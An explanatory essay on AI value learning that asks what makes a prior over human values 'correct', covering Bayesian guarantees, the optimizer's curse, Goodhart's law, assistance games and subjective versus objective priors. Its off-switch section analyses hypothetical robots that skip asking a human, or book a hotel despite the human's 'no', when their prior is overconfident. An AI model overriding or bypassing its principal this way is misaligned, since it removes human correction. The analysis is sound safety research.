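# What it would mean for a prior over human values to be correct

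## The guarantee that needs a correct prior

A prior over human values is a set of guesses about what a person, or humanity, wants, with a probability for each. Researchers in AI safety have proposed giving AI systems such a prior because nobody knows how to write human values down exactly. A system with one written goal pursues it even where it is mistaken, whereas a system with a prior can weigh several possible goals, learn from what people do, and avoid actions that would be terrible under one of the likelier guesses. The method draws on Bayesian statistics and decision theory, and it guarantees that, under certain conditions, the results of the system's choices are on average as good as the system predicted. One condition is that the prior is correct, but it is hard to say what that means, since nobody has observed a random process that assigns human values with known probabilities.

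### Value hypotheses and how they combine

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose an AI assistant arranges care for an old man who lives alone. It can arrange full care, with someone in the house all day, or light help, with a few visits a week. The designer, the person or group that builds the system and writes its prior, does not know what the man values most and so writes down two candidate utility functions. Full care is worth 10 if he values comfort most and −40 if he values independence most. Light help is worth 6 either way.

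Each candidate is a value hypothesis, a utility function that serves as a guess at what the man values. The prior is the probability she gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. If she gives "independence" 5% and "comfort" 95%, the expected utility of full care is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = 7.5, which is higher than the 6 for light help. Taking this probability-weighted average for every possible outcome produces a new utility function, called the mixture. Once no more evidence is coming, an agent that is unsure between the two hypotheses and maximizes expected utility acts exactly as it would if it were certain that its only goal was to maximize the mixture.

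The averaging needs a common scale, so the designer also had to decide how the harms compare with the benefits. By writing −40, she decided that full care harms an independent man four times as much as it benefits a comfort-loving man. If p is the probability of "independence", full care is worth 10 − 50p, so light help becomes the better choice when p passes 8%. If she had written −20 instead, that would happen at about 13%.

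Bayes' rule updates the probabilities on evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities are the posterior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work through a small case in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks and only the person knows which. At one point a person who wants shape A has a single good move, a block at the side. A person who wants shape B has two equally good moves, side or top, and picks each half the time. When the person puts a block at the side, a robot whose prior for A was b reaches a posterior for A of 2b/(1 + b), so a robot that started at 50% moves to 67%.

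A robot that started at 30% for A moves only to 46%, so it still considers B more likely and finishes shape B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when the prior for A is below one third, the person can do nothing at this point to prevent the wrong shape, at least if the robot interprets each move as if the person were working alone. Their remedy is a robot that treats the moves as deliberate signals. Evidence corrects a bad prior in many settings, but here the robot has to act before it has enough evidence.

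### Where agents with such priors come from

In 2011, Daniel Dewey described "value learners", agents that can learn and maximize an initially unknown utility function, provided someone tells them what counts as evidence about it. The best-known later version is the assistance game between a human and a robot, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the human can see. The game starts with a random draw of this parameter from a distribution that both players know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs only the current state of the world and its posterior over the parameter to act optimally.

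In one of their examples, the robot makes office supplies. It can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, a hidden parameter between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. When its turn comes, the robot needs only the average of θ under its posterior. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot makes only paperclips when its average for θ is above 5/9.

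People want such an agent mainly because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. A system that searches hard for the outcome that scores highest on an approximate goal will tend to find outcomes where the approximation fails.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turned the law into a theorem about agents that optimize a fixed stand-in for the designer's preferences. Unless the stand-in contains an impractically large amount of information about those preferences, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that uses no information about either the world or the designer. Their proof assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different clusters of outcomes, are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Real preferences have more structure,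 so the theorem probably overstates the difficulty somewhat. They suggest that the agent might avoid the problem by continuing to learn human preferences as it operates. Their argument also uses a probability distribution over values, because it treats the designer's true preferences as a random variable.

### Why a correct prior rules out disappointment

Let U be the true utility function and D the evidence the agent sees. Suppose U and D actually occur together with the probabilities that some distribution P assigns. Let E[U(a) | D] be the expected utility of action a given D, under P. After seeing D, the agent picks the action a(D) with the highest expected utility. Call that expected utility the promised value, m(D).

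Now hold the evidence fixed at some particular d. Among all the cases in which d comes up, the true utility of a(d) averages out at m(d), because that is what an expected value given d is. It makes no difference that a(d) won a contest against other actions. The contest depended only on d, and d is the same in all these cases. Then average over the different values of d, each as often as P has it occur. The result is

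E[U(a(D))] = E[m(D)].

On average, the utility the agent achieves equals the utility it expected. No other way of choosing based on D does better, since for every d the agent already takes the action with the highest expected utility. *AISC team report*, the write-up of a 2023 project at the research program AI Safety Camp, derives the same equality and explains that it holds because the agent calculates with the distribution from which the true utility function is drawn. The guarantee covers only the average, so individual cases can still go badly.

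The same argument fails for an agent that scores each option with a noisy estimate and takes the top score. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this failure the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their main example. Three options each have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each one with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, though the option it belongs to is worth 0. With ten options, that average rises to 1.54.

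The winning option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's overestimate, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the winner's overestimate averages at least zero.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options really differ in value, though by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 *Correction to* the 2006 paper recomputed the case in which the true values are −1, 0 and 1. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, but the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 printed in the original paper. The choice may still be sensible. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the problem is the forecast of how well the choice will turn out.

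A posterior average stays right on average when the agent picks the option that measures best, but an unbiased estimate does not. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many measurements of the same option, while a posterior average is right on average over all the options that would have produced the same measurement. The agent selects by measurement, so it needs the second property. Senn (2008) discusses a puzzle that the statistician Philip Dawid raised: a Bayesian's posterior for an option stays the same whether or not the option was picked for having the largest estimate. Senn finds nothing wrong with the mathematics, but concludes that priors "must be chosen with care".

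Suppose the three true values in the example also vary, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the measurement error stays the same. The highest estimate then averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages 0.60. Someone who knows the distribution of the true values can correct for this by applying Bayes' rule, which halves every estimate. The highest estimate then also averages 0.60, and the ranking of the options does not change.

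The ranking does change when some options are harder to measure than others. *AISC team report* simulates a case in which the size of the error varies randomly from option to option. There, a moderately high score raises an option's expected true value, but a very high score mostly indicates a large error, so the expected true value falls back toward the overall average. An agent with the right distribution passes over the top scorers and picks an option lower down the list, as one would hope from a system facing Goodhart's law. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, makes the related point that an agent loses this protection if it replaces its posterior with a single best guess.

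### Every prior passes its own test

The derivation doesn't depend on the choice of P, so the equality holds for any prior, however foolish, as long as the true utility functions in the calculation are drawn from that same prior. A designer who tests her system on imaginary people drawn from her own prior will therefore find no disappointment.

An analyst facing the same three noisy options wrongly thinks that the true values have a standard deviation of 2, when it is actually 1. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies each estimate by 0.8. In a simulation that draws true values from her prior, the promise and the result both average 1.51. When the true values come from the actual distribution, the promise averages 0.96 and the result 0.60. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), from the same statistics blog, states the general rule that Bayesian methods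 are right on average if the average is taken over the prior, but are generally wrong if the real distribution differs from it.

Analysts make this mistake with statistical models, which play the role of the prior. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The usual procedure fits a model to past data, picks the assignment that looks best under the model, and uses a model again to estimate the gain. In the simulation, it produced estimated gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. Fitting separate models on separate halves of the data for the choice and the estimate did not reliably help, because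 both models can share the same errors. The same reasoning applies to a prior over human values, and the problem there is if anything harder, because there is no equivalent of eventually finding out who got a job.

In the example of the old man's care, suppose there are three figures for the probability that he values independence most. The designer's credence, or degree of belief, was 5% when she wrote the prior. If she thought about it longer and talked to people who work with the elderly, she would settle on 9%. Among men of similar age and circumstances, 12% value independence most.

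| Probability of "independence" | Where the figure comes from | Full care | Light help | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Designer's credence | 7.5 | 6 | Full care |
| 9% | Her credence after reflection | 5.5 | 6 | Light help |
| 12% | Share among similar people | 4.0 | 6 | Light help |

The assistant has the 5% prior, so it arranges full care, with a promised value of 7.5. If 12% is correct, then out of a hundred such men, 88 get something worth 10 and 12 get something worth −40, an average of 4.0. That is 3.5 less than promised and 2 less than light help would have delivered. If 9% is correct, full care delivers 5.5, which is 0.5 less than light help. The size of the failure depends on which figure is correct, and the theorem can't determine that because it applies equally to all three.

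### Sampled, or believed

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, once argued that Bayesian reasoning defeats the optimizer's curse, a form of Goodhart's law. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that introduced many people in AI safety to the problem, made the same argument. Demski retracted the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The usual defense of the Bayesian agent is that once someone has expressed their uncertainty as a probability distribution over utility functions, maximizing expected value is the best anyone can do. Demski asks whether the true utility function is "really sampled from the given distribution, in some objective sense". If it is, and if the distribution also covers everything that can count as evidence, the defense succeeds.

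That condition can hold in a laboratory. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps a player build houses in a version of the game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible goals the player has in mind. At the start of each training round, the software picks the goal at random from a dataset of houses, so the simulated players' goals really do come from a distribution, which the researchers control. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with the assistant's help. But no comparable process assigned the old man his attachment to comfort or independence. Demski's own doubt is more general: a system is a small part of the world it acts in, and the world is far more complicated than any distribution the system could explicitly use.

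The defense also works if the distribution records somebody's exact uncertainty. Maximizing expected utility is then the best choice from that person's point of view, even if nothing was ever sampled from the distribution. Demski accepts this but doubts that the condition is ever met. The prior in a working system is simplified to fit in a computer, and people may not have precise degrees of belief for it to match. We can still hope that the prior is good enough, but the derivation doesn't define what would count as good enough.

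A rough prior is not necessarily much better than a single rough goal. Demski argues that a mixture of several not-quite-right utility functions is another not-quite-right utility function. The mixture may withstand a harder search than any of its parts before it fails, but there is no obvious reason to think the difference is large. *AISC team report* raises the same worry. The agent should maximize expected utility under the ideal distribution, but it cannot access that distribution, so it maximizes under an estimate, which is again a proxy. A distribution over possible distributions would only move the problem up another level. After months on the subject, the team wrote that they were confused about what a "correct" prior would have to satisfy.

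I find the second half of Demski's dilemma easier to underrate, because a designer can always produce a number when the software requires one.

In the care example she typed 5%. On another day she might have typed 7% or 10%, and at 10% the assistant would have arranged light help.

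## Correct as a faithful record of the designer's own uncertainty

For a subjective Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, and the designer writes a prior to tell the agent how strongly she believes each value hypothesis. The prior is correct if it reports those beliefs accurately.

The view goes back to three people who tried to make degrees of belief measurable. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed in 1926 to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used the price at which someone would take either side of a bet, and argued that all probability is degree of belief. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among uncertain options meet certain conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with probabilities for the facts and utilities for the results. None of these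 accounts requires a random process that generates human values, which makes them attractive to a designer who can't find one.

### Why she would hand over the decision

Let q be the designer's credences about which utility function U is true and what evidence D the agent will see. A policy π names an action π(d) for each possible piece of evidence d. By her lights, an agent that follows π will achieve on average

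E_q[U(π(D))] = Σ_d q(d) × E_q[U(π(d)) | d].

An agent with q as its prior takes the best action for each d, so no other policy has a larger total.

The policies she compares include deciding everything herself today and following any rule of thumb she could write down. Her credences have to cover the evidence as well as the values, since q includes how likely a person with given values is to say or do what the agent observes. A designer who accurately copies her beliefs about values but installs a crude model of behavior hasn't given the agent her credences.

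The designer can also get the prior wrong in simpler ways. Suppose she is building a travel assistant for a client, Alice, who cares most about either rest or saving money. The designer might believe "money" to degree 60% but type 50%, or round her beliefs to something the software can handle. Her beliefs might be inconsistent. If she gives 60% to both "rest" and "money", she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Alice cares most about rest, and 60 cents for the matching ticket on money. She would then spend $1.20 to get back exactly $1. De Finetti used sure losses like this to argue that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. She might also leave out something she knows, such as Alice's complaint about her last hotel bill.

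### Numbers that nobody has

A designer has no opinion about most of the functions in a vast space of utility functions. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) accepts Bayesian decision theory as essentially right for people in "opinionated equilibrium", who have reached a judgment on everything relevant and thought through its implications, but he says people are rarely in that state. Savage's theorem assumes that a person can rank any two options, which Bradley considers a condition the proof needs rather than a requirement of rationality.

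In practice the designer writes a formula, which also implies opinions she never formed. Suppose she lists 100 things that people may care about and gives each an uncertain weight, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. She is only 62% confident that any one of them counts in an outcome's favor. If she also treats the weights as independent, which looks harmless, the total for an outcome that raises all 100 by one unit has an average of 30 and a standard deviation of only 10. An agent with this prior will be 99.9% sure that the outcome is good. The designer never believed that and would probably reject it, because whatever made her misjudge one weight could have made her misjudge the rest. She can add a shared error to the formula and check again, but she can't check every consequence.

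The designer needs a precise probability only when a decision depends on it. Suppose a quiet, expensive hotel is worth 20 if Alice cares most about rest and −10 if she cares most about money, while a cheap hostel is worth 0 either way. The hotel is then the better choice whenever the probability of "rest" exceeds one third. A designer whose belief lies between 40% and 60% clearly prefers the hotel. If her belief lies between 25% and 45%, several priors record it equally well but lead to different bookings, and the delegation argument gives no reason to pick one over another. (Some theorists would have her give the agent the whole set of priors.) The problem is likely to be worst for a capable agent that searches through strange and extreme outcomes, because the designer has thought about those least.

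### Best by whose expectation

The delegation argument takes its average over q. In the earlier example, a nurse who thought the old man 12% likely to value independence most would expect 4.0 from the assistant, while the designer expects 7.5. If the designer is overconfident, the agent is too, and later evidence won't necessarily correct this. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that a Bayesian can learn from many observations that its estimates are systematically off and still keep some of the error after updating.

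The subjective Bayesian replies that she can act only on her own credences. Someone who wants her to use 12% has to give her a reason, and if she accepts it, her credence changes and 12% becomes the faithful number. The same reply covers some overconfidence. If she knows that only 80 of her last 100 judgments made with 95% confidence were right, and has no reason to think the next one is different, her considered credence is nearer 80%, and entering 95% would leave out evidence she has.

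That reply works as advice to the designer. By her own standards, she can't do better than to act on all her beliefs, including those about her own reliability. But it doesn't correct mistakes she can't detect, and it doesn't assure people who don't share her credences. The nurse can agree that the designer chose sensibly and still expect the assistant to disappoint. This seems to me the view's most serious weakness when a system affects many people who had no part in writing its prior.

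### Weight times scale

Savage's method can't always recover a person's probabilities from her choices. To find out whether someone thinks event A is more likely than event B, he asks which one she would rather bet on for the same prize. Choosing A shows that she thinks A is more likely only if the prize is worth as much to her when A happens as when B does. When it isn't, decision theorists call her utility state-dependent.

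*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses a well-known case in which Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Smith is a surgeon, so a decision theorist tries to learn his opinion of her chances by offering him bets. Suppose he thinks the chances are even, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. He then values a dollar paid if she survives twice as much as a dollar paid if she dies, and the theorist concludes that he gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving. If he would care about nothing at all after her death, the theorist concludes that he thinks her death is impossible. His choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions in both cases.

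In a prior over values the unknown state is the utility function itself, so the worth of an outcome depends on the state by design. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the weights of the hypotheses U₁, U₂ and so on. The agent ranks each action a by

V(a) = p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + …

Doubling every utility under U₂ changes V exactly as doubling p₂ would. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 then divides V by the same number for every action and leaves the ranking alone. In general, one can multiply each weight by any positive number and divide that hypothesis's utilities by the same number without changing a single choice. Alice's hotel comes out the same in each of these rows, with the hostel always worth 0:

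| Probability of "rest" | Probability of "money" | Hotel if "rest" | Hotel if "money" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 20 | −10 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 16 | −12 | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 10 | −30 | 2 |

Bradley notes that the middle row is always available, because one can describe anyone who maximizes expected utility over finitely many states as thinking them all equally likely, by moving any differences in probability into the utilities. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the point in 1990 with currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen next year, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 200. She seems to think the two rates equally likely. But 100 yen will be worth a dollar at the first rate and 50 cents at the second, so if the prizes are in yen, she seems to give the first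 rate a probability of two thirds.

Evidence doesn't distinguish the rows either. If Alice books a cheap flight, and that is twice as likely when she cares most about money, Bayes' rule doubles the "money" weight relative to the other in every row, and the agent in every row switches to the hostel. The rows can remain indistinguishable even if the behavior model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Larger utilities then predict more consistent choices, but a designer can cancel this effect by assuming that the person is also more error-prone under the hypothesis with larger utilities. Requiring the same error rate under every hypothesis amounts to choosing a rule for the scale.

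The delegation argument still holds, because the agent needs only the products of weight and scale. If those match the designer's preferences, it will choose as she would. But she can't check a weight without also considering its scale. If she honestly reports 40% for "rest" and then, for tidiness, writes each hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 10, she has altered her prior just as she would by entering a different probability.

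The designer could state her credences, and choices would then fix the scale. Ramsey distrusted such reports because "no one feels strongly about the things he takes for granted", and he and Savage preferred to ask people how they would act. Small side bets might help, since ten dollars is worth about the same to the designer whatever Alice wants from a holiday. But someone would have to settle the bets, which may be possible for Alice's taste in hotels but is hard to imagine for what humanity ultimately values.

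Savage answered Mr. Smith's case by describing the prizes more fully, for instance as "$50 and the operation has failed." His theory then requires people to rank impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" whatever happens to Mrs. Smith. He told the economist Robert Aumann that such options serve like construction lines in geometry. Baccelli prefers an approach due to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, which asks Mr. Smith to rank lotteries that stipulate the chance of his wife's survival. His own opinion of her chances doesn't affect these rankings, so they reveal how much money means to him if she lives and if she dies. Dividing this out of his ordinary choices leaves his beliefs. Baccelli accepts that some of these rankings correspond to no choice anyone could make, since they compare situations in which Mr. Smith would hold conflicting beliefs. In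 a later paper, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli also argues against the received view that the problem has a solution only when the person can influence which state comes about. A designer needs this argument to be right because she can't influence what Alice values.

For a prior over values, the lottery question would be how much worse it is to send a money-minded Alice to the hotel than to send a rest-loving Alice to the hostel. A designer who knows Alice may have an answer, but the method doesn't supply one if the designer has none.

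A fixed rule could supply it, such as giving the best outcome under each hypothesis 1 and the worst 0. With weights of 40% on "rest" and 60% on "money", the hotel then scores 0.4 and the hostel 0.6, which reverses the choice implied by the designer's own numbers. Now add a luxury suite, worth 20 to a rest-loving Alice and −40 to a money-minded one. The suite becomes the worst outcome under "money", which raises the hotel's score under that hypothesis from 0 to 0.75. The hotel now wins by 0.85 to 0.6, even though the suite scores only 0.4 and would not be chosen. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't record anything the designer believes.

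### An off switch and the robot's own prior

Even a designer with perfectly clear credences may build an agent that doesn't share them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game where this matters. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to allow it or press the off switch. Acting is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human.

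*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with Stuart Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who may book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise he gets 0, so asking is worth 18 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse for the robot than its best alternative if the human decides rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot also thinks U could be either positive or negative.

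They calculate the gain using the robot's credences, which they assume match the distribution from which U is drawn. This assumption hardly matters if the human never errs. Asking then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it does at least as well as either alternative in every case. A robot with a badly wrong prior would still ask, unless its prior ruled out either positive or negative values of U and so left it indifferent.

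The prior starts to matter as soon as the human can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where S measures how steeply the human's chance of saying yes rises with U, and C is the probability that the human will overrule the robot's best guess. The robot works out both S and C from its own belief. So a robot that is very sure of itself, with a small σ² and a large μ, will tend not to ask. Making it unsure of everything isn't a solution, because a robot that learns too little from what people tell it serves them badly. In their simulation, the robot delivered the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior.

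Neth gives two reasons why a robot might not defer even if it is uncertain. One is that it might not want the information it would get by deferring. The deference result rests on the same reasoning as the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that have imprecise credences, sometimes prefer not to know. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should give some probability to updating wrongly. Neth argues that any such probability makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

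His other reason is that Alice's answer may mislead. She may lie, deceive herself, or speak over a bad line. Suppose Rob is more confident than before and considers any value between −10 and 90 equally likely, so that booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answers are always right, asking her and following the answer is worth 40.5. If they are wrong with probability ε, it is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob would still want to hear the answer if he could ignore it. At ε = 2%, a "no" leaves him 16% confident that she would like the hotel. He would book it anyway, because it is worth 45 on average if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't.

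With the first prior, where the values ran from −40 to 60, asking Alice is better than booking without asking until she answers wrongly about 31% of the time. Suppose the designer holds that prior, Rob has the more confident one, and Alice answers wrongly 5% of the time. Rob books without asking, which is worth 10 under the designer's prior, while asking would have been worth 16.7. Neth remarks that the right prior over preferences is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function, and people wanted the off switch to avoid that difficulty. A faithful prior makes Rob defer exactly when the designer would want him to, but if the prior is unfaithful, the designer can't count on Rob's deference to make up for it.

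### One prior for everyone

Assistance games avoid this kind of mismatch by assuming that both players know the distribution from which the human's values are drawn. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit. It starts from the robot's subjective belief about U and, using a device due to the game theorist John Harsanyi, treats that belief as the distribution, known to both players, from which nature draws U.

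The human in these games already knows her own values, so she needs the shared prior only to work out what the robot thinks. Without it she may send the wrong signals. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a person who overestimates the probability the robot initially gives to the shape she wants may make her usual move, expecting the robot to finish that shape, and see it build the other one. The optimal strategies in an assistance game are the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her values, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real system would have to handle coordination failures.

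The general version, which economists call the common-prior assumption, is that all the players' beliefs come from updating a single prior, so people disagree only because they have seen different things. Almost all of game theory and the economics of information uses it. Aumann proved in 1976 that if people with a common prior have common knowledge of their probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Critics object that people who seem rational often disagree in public. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let utilities differ from person to person but not probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each individual.

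In 1998, Faruk Gul and Aumann disagreed about what the common prior assumption means. Gul objected that in many of these models there was never a time before the players received their private information. The modeler constructs the prior from the players' present beliefs, so an argument about what they would have believed at that earlier stage has nothing to refer to. Aumann answered that the assumption can be stated in terms of present beliefs alone. Roughly, a common prior exists when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that every player expects to win. If the players in a finite model agree on which cases are possible, then their beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs up to any fixed number of levels, also fit some model with a common prior, so the assumption restricts these beliefs less than it seems to. The economist Hedoin proposes reinterpreting the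 assumption as a claim that players reason symmetrically, which would make it less dependent on Bayesian ideas.

Gul's objection applies fully to assistance games, because Alice was never ignorant of her tastes while sharing a prior about them with Rob. A subjective Bayesian designer may or may not believe that Alice and Rob share a prior. If the designer thinks Alice mistakes Rob for a cautious assistant when he is a confident one, the designer should write that into the behavior model. Rob's posterior over Alice's values may then no longer be enough for him to act well, since he also has to keep track of what Alice wrongly expects of him. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the idea that "anything can happen" once priors differ, so such a game can still be worth analyzing.

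## Correct as what people would believe under ideal conditions

When the nurse disputes the designer's 5%, she probably means that the designer has missed something, not only that her own number is different. On the view behind that complaint, a prior is correct if it contains the credences a person would hold after using the evidence well. The designer can then report her belief exactly and still have the wrong prior. The correct figure would be the 9% the designer would settle on, not the 5% she typed.

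### Three ways to improve a belief

The least demanding improvement removes the contradictions in the designer's beliefs without changing her evidence. Suppose she knows that the old man turned down a room in his daughter's house, and thinks there is a 20% chance that he did so out of pride. If he did, she would put "independence" at 25%, and otherwise at 2.5%. These figures imply a probability of 7%, but she has put it at 5%. She has to change at least one figure, but coherence doesn't determine which. She could raise the 5% to 7%, or she could keep the 5% and lower the 25% to 15%.

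Even this is harder than it looks, because people combine evidence badly. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives an example in *E = K, but what about R?* in which a whole number is drawn at random from 1 to 100. A reliable device reports that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50, so it is odd with probability 25/26. A second report, that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, would on its own also make it odd with probability 25/26. Together, the reports prove that the number is 50, which is even.

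The designer could also gather more evidence, which in her case leads to 9% and so to light help.

Long reflection might change her estimate of harm as well as the probability. After imagining the man's days in detail, she might decide that full care would harm an independent man by 20, not 40. Light help is then better only above 13%, so at 9% the assistant should arrange full care. Making her beliefs coherent, at 7%, favors full care, adding fuller evidence favors light help, and adding reflection favors full care again.

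### Better beliefs about values, or better values

An ideally informed person's beliefs about the old man's values may differ from the values the old man would have if he were ideally informed. Suppose he has never had help in the house and hates the idea. Anyone with all the evidence would be 95% sure that he now values independence most. But the evidence also shows that nearly all such men care more about comfort after a month with a good carer and don't want to go back. An assistant with ideal credences about his present values would arrange light help, since full care is worth −37.5 on average. An assistant with equally good credences about the values he would have after the month would arrange full care. Both use the evidence perfectly, but they choose differently because their hypotheses are about his values at different times.

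Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish two meanings of "human preferences": the preferences people actually have, and those they would have with full information and faultless reasoning. The designer has to choose one of these targets before anyone can ask whether her credences about it are ideal. The facts may not settle the choice. The month with a carer may have taught the man something about himself, or only accustomed him to being looked after.

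### What the evidence supports

Some philosophers, including Williamson in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), hold that evidence supports a hypothesis to a certain degree regardless of what anyone believes. Williamson equates a person's evidence with everything she knows, so the probability of a hypothesis on her evidence is its probability given all she knows. His example is a Holocaust denier, who may be consistent and completely certain even though the denial is improbable on the denier's own evidence. Similarly, a designer convinced that old people like being looked after may satisfy all of de Finetti's conditions and still have a prior that her evidence doesn't support.

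These probabilities need a starting distribution. Williamson says that it measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation", and denies that it represents the credences of any agent, even an ideal one. Eder reconstructs his argument in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*. Suppose a logical truth is so complicated that, on our evidence, it is very probable that nobody strongly believes it. Because it is a logical truth, "nobody strongly believes it" is equivalent to "it is true and nobody strongly believes it", so an ideal agent must give both the same credence. But no one can sensibly be confident of the second claim, since that means strongly believing the truth while being confident that nobody does. An ideal agent would believe the logical truth and know that she did, so her evidence would differ from ours, and there is no such thing as what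 she would believe on our evidence.

The argument applies to the designer, whose evidence includes her own record of misjudging what people want. An ideal version of her would have no such record, so if the real designer copied that version's credences, she might not allow enough for her own errors.

Eder questions some of the premises and also offers a way around the conclusion. One can ask what credences a person ought to have on her evidence, instead of what an ideal agent would believe. That question suits the designer better because she doesn't have to imagine a flawless agent, but it still doesn't give her specific credences.

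### Why "assume nothing" is not an instruction

Objective Bayesians tried to derive the correct prior probabilities. E. T. Jaynes, an American physicist, held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. In 1957 he proposed that, of all the distributions that fit what they know, they choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If they know only the list of possibilities, this gives every possibility the same probability.

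The result depends on how the designer wrote the list. If the list contains "comfort" and "independence", independence gets one half. If the designer splits independence into "not relying on strangers" and "not relying on family", it gets two thirds in total.

A continuous scale has the same problem. Let t be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the man gives to comfort relative to independence. Someone trying to assume nothing about t might treat every value as equally likely, which gives a probability of 0.5 that t exceeds 0.5. A colleague with the same aim who prefers to work with t² might treat every value of t² as equally likely. Since t exceeds 0.5 exactly when t² exceeds 0.25, she would give a probability of 0.75.

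Whether a prior is uniform over θ or over θ² can change what a machine does. In the office-supplies game, a paperclip is worth θ, and the robot makes only paperclips if its average for θ is above 5/9. If θ is uniform, the average is 1/2 and the robot makes fifty of each item. If θ² is uniform, the average is 2/3, so the robot makes 90 paperclips, worth 60 in total, and nothing else. Evidence gradually removes the difference. Suppose each choice the robot watches favors paperclips with probability θ. After four choices, split two and two, the averages are 0.50 and 0.57, and the two priors still lead to different actions. After ten evenly split choices, the averages are 0.50 and 0.54, and the robot makes fifty of each item under either prior.

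Jaynes answered that a full statement of a problem often contains a symmetry that picks out one scale. For instance, someone who doesn't know the unit of length should have a prior that stays the same when the unit changes. It is hard to see what symmetry would do this for comfort and independence. The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives equivalent priors for t and t², but the prior depends on how the evidence will be collected. A robot that plans to watch ten choices gets a different prior from one that plans to watch until the person has chosen paperclips five times, and it is strange for beliefs about someone's values to depend on that plan.

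### One rational answer or several

Even if no formula delivers the ideal credence, there might still be exactly one. Roger White defended this uniqueness thesis in 2005, arguing that for any body of evidence and any proposition, there is only one rational attitude to take. Permissivists reject it. If uniqueness is true, the designer and the nurse can't both be right on the same evidence, and the correct prior is the same for everyone with that evidence. If it is false, a prior is correct only for a particular person.

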